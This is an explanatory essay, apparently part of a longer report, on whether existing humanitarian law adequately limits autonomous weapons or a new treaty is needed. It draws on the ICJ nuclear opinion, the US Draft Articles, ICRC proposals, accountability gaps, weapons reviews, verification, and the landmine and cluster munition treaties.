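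The states that wanted the International Court of Justice to declare nuclear weapons illegal could rely on far stronger resolutions than those on autonomous weapons. The first, resolution 1653 of 1961, expressly proclaimed the use of nuclear weapons illegal, and later ones repeated this. The court said that whether a resolution is evidence of a customary rule depends on its content, the conditions of its adoption, and whether states accept the norm as law. The nuclear resolutions did not establish such a rule, partly because many states voted against them or abstained. The judges found, by 11 votes to 3, that there was no comprehensive and universal prohibition of nuclear weapons as such.

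The votes on autonomous weapons have been much less divided than the vote on Resolution 1653, on nuclear weapons, which passed by 55 to 20 with 26 abstentions. No more than five states have voted against any of the recent texts, so on this point the argument from custom is stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel, whose practice carries particular weight.

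The content of the resolutions is a bigger problem. The court noted that resolution 1653 applied general humanitarian rules to nuclear weapons, and inferred that the General Assembly knew of no specific rule against them, since it could otherwise have cited one. It also took the yearly requests for a treaty as evidence that many states wanted a prohibition. The resolutions on autonomous weapons reaffirm the general rules and call for further work on an instrument, but do not declare the weapons illegal. Even a unanimous vote for such a text would not prove that states believe a ban exists.

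State practice is also evidence against an existing ban. Opponents of nuclear weapons could cite fifty years of non-use, yet the International Court of Justice still found the emerging legal conviction that their use was illegal in tension with "the still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence". Autonomous weapons have no comparable record of non-use, since armed forces have relied for decades on weapons like the Phalanx gun and the radar-hunting Harpy. New Zealand, one of the states that proposed a new protocol in November 2026, has Phalanx guns on its frigates.

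A narrower customary rule, against autonomous weapons that target people, is easier to imagine. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. But restraint creates custom only if states hold back because they believe the law requires it, and the International Court of Justice refused to infer such a belief from the non-use of nuclear weapons. The ICRC asks states to write this limit into a treaty and warns that current trends are eroding it.

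The court also considered whether nuclear weapons might break the general rules of humanitarian law so thoroughly that no specific ban was necessary, which is the same kind of argument O'Connell makes about autonomous weapons. The judges found nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with those rules, but could not conclude that every use would violate them. Britain had suggested a low-yield strike on warships on the high seas as a possible exception. The court held, by the president's casting vote after a seven-to-seven split, that use would "generally" be unlawful, but it left open an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Lawful uses are much easier to find for autonomous weapons than for nuclear ones.

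### The same error rate in a town and at sea

Suppose an army sends an armed drone over a town where 2,000 people are outdoors, 20 of them enemy fighters. The drone's software detects 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the civilians. These figures are hypothetical, but software with these rates would sound accurate.

- Fighters that the drone flags: 95% of 20, which is 19.
- Civilians that it flags: 1% of 1,980, which is about 20.

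Slightly more than half of the people the drone flags are civilians. It flags nearly all the fighters and only a small share of the civilians, but civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, so the flagged civilians slightly outnumber the flagged fighters.

Attacking everyone the drone flags would be unlawful. A commander who knows these figures knows that a flag is right no more than half the time, and Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States is not a party to the Protocol, but in *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, the U.S. Department of Defense recognises a similar legal duty to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The army could lawfully use the flags as leads and have someone check each one before deciding whether to attack.

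*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a case that seems to support the opposite conclusion. A bomb dropped on an enemy command centre in a city would kill everyone inside, including five to ten civilians. A small armed drone would kill all the soldiers but also three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle. The article argues that the attacker may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb, because both are aimed at the command centre and the drone kills fewer civilians. Even if that is right, it doesn't justify the commander's use of a drone in the town, where there is no building or other military objective to attack, only individuals, and the drone cannot tell which of them are fighters.

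Now suppose the same machine, with the same error rates, looks for warships instead of fighters. The navy sends it to an area of open sea that contains an enemy fleet and no civilians. It will miss about one warship in twenty, but there are no civilians for it to flag by mistake. The commander may lawfully use it, provided limits on time and area keep it away from merchant and hospital ships and it does not attack crews who have surrendered.

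Neither the Protocol nor the customary rules set an error rate above which a weapon becomes illegal, and the ICRC maintains that nobody can reduce the necessary assessments to numbers. A false-alarm rate of 1% rules out automatic attacks in the town but may not matter at sea.

Article 36 allows for this difference, because a weapons review has to establish whether the law would prohibit a weapon in *some or all* circumstances. A weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is probably unlawful in all circumstances. The drone in the example is unlawful in some, and a ship's anti-missile gun in fewer still. Existing law forbids some designs and many uses of autonomous weapons, but it does not forbid autonomous weapons as a class.

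## Whether existing law is enough or a new treaty is needed

Governments on both sides of the treaty dispute accept that no specific ban on autonomous weapons exists. One side thinks the general rules of humanitarian law already set the right limits if applied carefully, while the other thinks some important limits are missing, above all on autonomous weapons that target people.

### The case for relying on existing law

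In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States gave the fullest version of the argument that existing law is enough. It said that humanitarian law "already provides the applicable framework of prohibitions and regulations". As evidence, it cited air-defence systems that can select and engage targets, such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which states have used for decades "without legal controversy".

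Washington does want states to spell out how the existing rules apply. Together with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it proposed a set of "Draft Articles" that do this. By 2025 Czechia, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined the sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Under the articles, nobody may design an autonomous weapon to:

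- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
- carry out attacks that would invariably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage;
- carry out attacks for which its commanders and operators would not be responsible.

These prohibitions are based on existing humanitarian law, so they add little to it. The word "invariably" also sets a high bar, since a weapon that caused excessive harm in nine attacks out of ten would not meet it.

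For other autonomous weapons, the articles require people to rely on the machine in good faith and with due diligence. Whether their reliance is lawful may depend on how well the autonomous function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. A ship's crew facing a missile ten seconds away could presumably rely on the machine more readily than an officer who has an afternoon to study a building.

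The United States also argues on humanitarian grounds that new bans might leave armies with "dumb" weapons that put civilians at greater risk. Software can combine data from several sensors to identify a target and can aim at a particular point on it, and better information lets a commander wait longer before ordering a strike. The submission also distinguishes control from judgement. An operator who reflexively approves every strike the system recommends has control of the weapon but exercises little judgement. This is a good objection to any treaty that relies mainly on human approval of each strike.

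The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the argument. The submission cites the Phalanx, which hits incoming missiles better than a human gunner could, and a US Air Force system that takes over when a pilot is about to fly into the ground. Neither system has to distinguish combatants from civilians. Settling the matter would require publicly verifiable data on civilian casualties from comparable attacks with and without a person choosing the targets. Armed forces rarely publish such data.

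In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, Edwards (2026) quotes the later working paper in which the United States proposed a non-binding text. The United States argues that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious. It adds that states could adopt and update non-binding rules faster as the technology changes, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. Breaking Defense (2023) reported an American fear that a treaty would disadvantage only the countries that complied.

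Russia, India and Israel have all resisted a treaty at some point, in different ways. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the answer lay "purely in full compliance" with the CCW, its protocols and humanitarian law. It also called the humanitarian concerns behind new bans "very often invented", according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* (2026). In November, Russia reportedly objected even to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*), although the title of the American Draft Articles includes the word "prohibitions".

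India voted against the first General Assembly resolution in 2023. But at the September 2026 meeting, it called the Group's definition and two-tier elements "an important accomplishment" and asked that any instrument avoid "a fragmentation of the normative sphere". India now seems to object more to a treaty that splits the major powers than to new rules as such. Israel voted against the October 2026 draft, and Stop Killer Robots lists it among about a dozen states that oppose a binding instrument.

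### The case for a treaty

The ICRC holds that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". It wants to ban some of these weapons, but not all. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) supports a ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also proposes a ban on developing or using weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people.

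The ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly state existing law more clearly, as the working paper acknowledges, but the ban on targeting people would be new. Suppose an army wants to send a drone to find and kill enemy soldiers in a trench line that civilians have long since left. The Draft Articles would allow this if the commander relies on the drone in good faith and takes the required precautions, but the ICRC's proposal would prohibit it even then. Both sides describe their proposals as a two-tier approach, so it is hard to tell from a government's support for "two tiers" whether it wants new law.

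For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would limit targets to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it carries troops, but a drone may find it an hour later, when it is carrying commuters. A tank is much less likely to become a protected object between launch and strike. Earlier drafts of the Group's text contained this limit, and the ICRC wanted it restored.

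The ICRC adds that governments might use autonomous anti-personnel weapons against their own populations. Human rights law allows police to use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A machine that fires when it detects a person could hardly meet that standard. However, the CCW covers armed conflict, so a protocol to it might not cover police use.

The moral objection to letting machines target humans would apply even to a drone that never hit a civilian, so greater accuracy would not resolve it. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in August 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line" by letting machines do this. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that Guterres has called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant"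 and quotes an ICRC expert's view that they reduce a human life to data.

Campaigners want a broader ban than the ICRC does. Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that operate without "meaningful human control" as well as those that target people. The United States rejects that term, and Stop Killer Robots complains in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that the Group's focus on compliance with existing law risks downplaying the idea. Both organisations were still willing to start from a weaker text. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states at the Group's last session to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it, arguing that anything less would undo 12 years of discussion. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and thinks one could be negotiated in a year.

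### Governments in between

Britain, France and Germany belong to neither camp. None of them voted against the October 2026 draft that called for negotiations, and in November all three accepted a mandate that leaves the instrument's legal force open. Britain co-sponsored the Draft Articles, so its view of the law is close to the American one. France told the September meeting that it hoped for a mandate "to discuss a future instrument", but did not say whether the instrument should be binding. France, Germany, Belgium and Singapore had also written a working paper that compared the options and deliberately recommended none.

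Japan, another sponsor of the Draft Articles, gave the clearest reason for this caution. It wants rules that are universal and effective, and argued that the CCW offers the best chance of getting them because the major powers already belong to it. The drawback is that those powers can refuse to agree for as long as they like.

### How clear the limits are

The United States agrees with treaty supporters that states should go beyond reaffirming the general rules and explain how they apply. They still disagree about how specific the explanation should be and whether it should be binding. The Draft Articles list factors for a commander to weigh but set no fixed limit on time, area or type of target. The ICRC's restriction to military objectives by nature is easier to follow, but it would forbid an army to use an autonomous weapon against a bus full of soldiers even when the attack would otherwise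 be lawful.

*Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) describes a collection of realistic scenarios for the use of these weapons, produced by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Giving the same scenarios to legal advisers from a dozen armed forces, who would answer separately, could test whether the general rules are clear enough. If the advisers mostly agreed on which missions were lawful, the case for relying on existing law would look much stronger. If one country's lawyers approved a mission that another's called a war crime, it would be hard to argue that commanders already know their limits.

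### Who answers for a machine's mistake

Supporters and opponents of a treaty agree that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026) and the American submission both take this position. Human Rights Watch still warns, with some justification, of a gap in accountability.

The gap comes from the mental element in criminal law. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a person commits the war crime of attacking civilians only by intentionally directing an attack at them. If a commander launches a well-tested drone at what the available information suggests is a tank column, and it hits a convoy of refugees instead, neither the commander nor the programmer intended to attack civilians. Command responsibility doesn't easily fill the gap, because it concerns crimes by subordinates, and a drone cannot commit a crime.

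However, human error produces similar results. In 2015 the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a Taliban position and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none, saying the crew had not known they were attacking a hospital. Autonomy probably makes this worse by spreading the decisions among more people, including engineers who may have left their company years earlier.

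State responsibility does not generally require criminal intent, so it covers more cases than criminal liability does. But if commanders took every feasible precaution and the machine still failed, the state may not have violated the law. A treaty could help by requiring each weapon to have a time limit and a list of permitted targets. Investigators could then prove that someone had ignored those limits without having to prove what that person intended.

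The United States suggests that automatic logs could improve accountability. That is plausible, since a soldier's memory is a poor record of a firefight, but the army under investigation would normally hold the logs. The best test would be a real case in which independent investigators had full access to the logs of an autonomous weapon after a wrongful strike, and found whether any person or state could be held accountable. No court seems to have heard such a case yet.

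### Whether weapons reviews catch bad systems

Opponents of a treaty rely heavily on weapons reviews, which are supposed to stop unlawful weapons before soldiers receive them. Article 36, which requires these reviews, binds more than 170 states, but only a small minority are known to have a standing procedure for them. One diplomatic draft described lifecycle safeguards, including reviews, as coming "in addition to" states' legal obligations. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for the phrase to be removed because many states already have a legal duty to conduct reviews.

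Governments also review their own weapons and need not publish the results. A weapon that learns, or that receives new software every few weeks, may no longer match the version that lawyers approved. Good testing would help, and the American directive already requires it. The ICRC wants a treaty to require tests in varied operational environments.

Reviewers apply the law as it stands, so more testing cannot make up for a missing rule. A competent and honest review could approve a machine that finds and attacks soldiers on its own. Similarly, a US Army legal memorandum concluded in 1988 that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers would not cause unnecessary suffering, and in 1995 states adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind.

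Almost nobody outside defence ministries can judge whether reviews under existing law catch bad systems. Governments could change that by publishing how many autonomous weapons their reviewers had rejected or restricted, and why. A review process that had never rejected anything would inspire little confidence. Governments could also have reviewers from several countries examine the same system independently.

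### Defining and verifying a ban

Defining these weapons now looks like the smaller obstacle to a treaty. The Group agreed on a description in September 2026, though parts of it remain unsettled, and a treaty could prohibit a narrower category. The ICRC's wording about the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty, which states have applied for more than 25 years.

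A ban can also achieve little if it defines the weapons it covers narrowly. In a 2022 paper for the Group, China listed the features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it killed indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government could support a ban on it without giving up anything it was building.

Verification is much harder. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that a pilot flies by remote control may look exactly like one that chooses its own targets. The difference may be a software update, which an army could remove before an inspection and reinstall afterwards. Logs might show whether a person selected a target, but an army probably wouldn't keep them honestly and show them to a rival.

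This is a serious weakness, but treaties on the conduct of war often work without inspectors. The CCW's laser protocol has none, and the landmine treaty relies mainly on states' own reports. Investigators can also learn a lot from captured weapons, as Ukrainian military intelligence did when it took apart Russia's V2U drones. A trial could measure how often engineers can distinguish drones that are able to select targets from those that aren't, with and without access to the software. If they failed even with the software, states could still agree on a ban but would have little ability to check compliance.

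### A treaty without the main military powers

The consensus rule has led some supporters of a treaty to look for other routes, including one within the CCW itself. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, the Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 parties and counted 66 in August 2026 that were ready to negotiate from the Group's text, though some of them may not be willing to override the United States and Russia. Palestine asked for such a conference if the November meeting failed to agree on negotiations, and Panama also raised Article 8. However, the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the CCW, which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so a majority could convene the conference and still be blocked from adopting a protocol.

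The General Assembly is another route to a treaty. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3. States can also negotiate on their own, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks in the CCW had failed to produce a ban. Løvold argues that governments serious about autonomous weapons must now look outside the CCW, and Stop Killer Robots says willing states should go ahead without the others.

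Any of these routes could produce a treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined it. The landmine and cluster munition treaties are the best evidence of what such a treaty can achieve. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined either. Even so, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost disappeared. The treaties affected some outsiders too. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, partly because of the political climate around them.

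The war in Ukraine has since strained both treaties. Russia has laid mines across much of Ukraine, and both armies have fired cluster munitions, some of which the United States supplied to Ukraine from 2023. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending its participation in the landmine treaty, which does not allow a country at war to complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

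These withdrawals support the American argument that a treaty restrains only those who comply. The five countries that left the landmine treaty all border Russia, which never accepted the ban. But about 160 states remain in the treaty. The treaties seem to have changed conduct where the weapons were not very useful or the country felt safe, but much less where a government feared invasion.

Autonomous weapons may be harder to ban than anti-personnel mines. By 1997, many armies considered those mines dispensable, and campaigners could point to thousands of maimed civilians. Armed forces now expect autonomy to become more useful, partly because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot. They would give up less under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people than under a ban on all autonomous weapons, since they could keep their anti-missile guns and weapons that home in on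 radars.

We cannot know whether a new treaty would work until it exists. The best evidence would then come from countries that had refused to join. If they stopped exporting anti-personnel autonomous weapons, or began to deny using them, the treaty would be having some effect on them. If members began to leave as soon as a neighbour deployed the weapons, the treaty would be failing as the landmine treaty has on Russia's border, where several countries have withdrawn from it.
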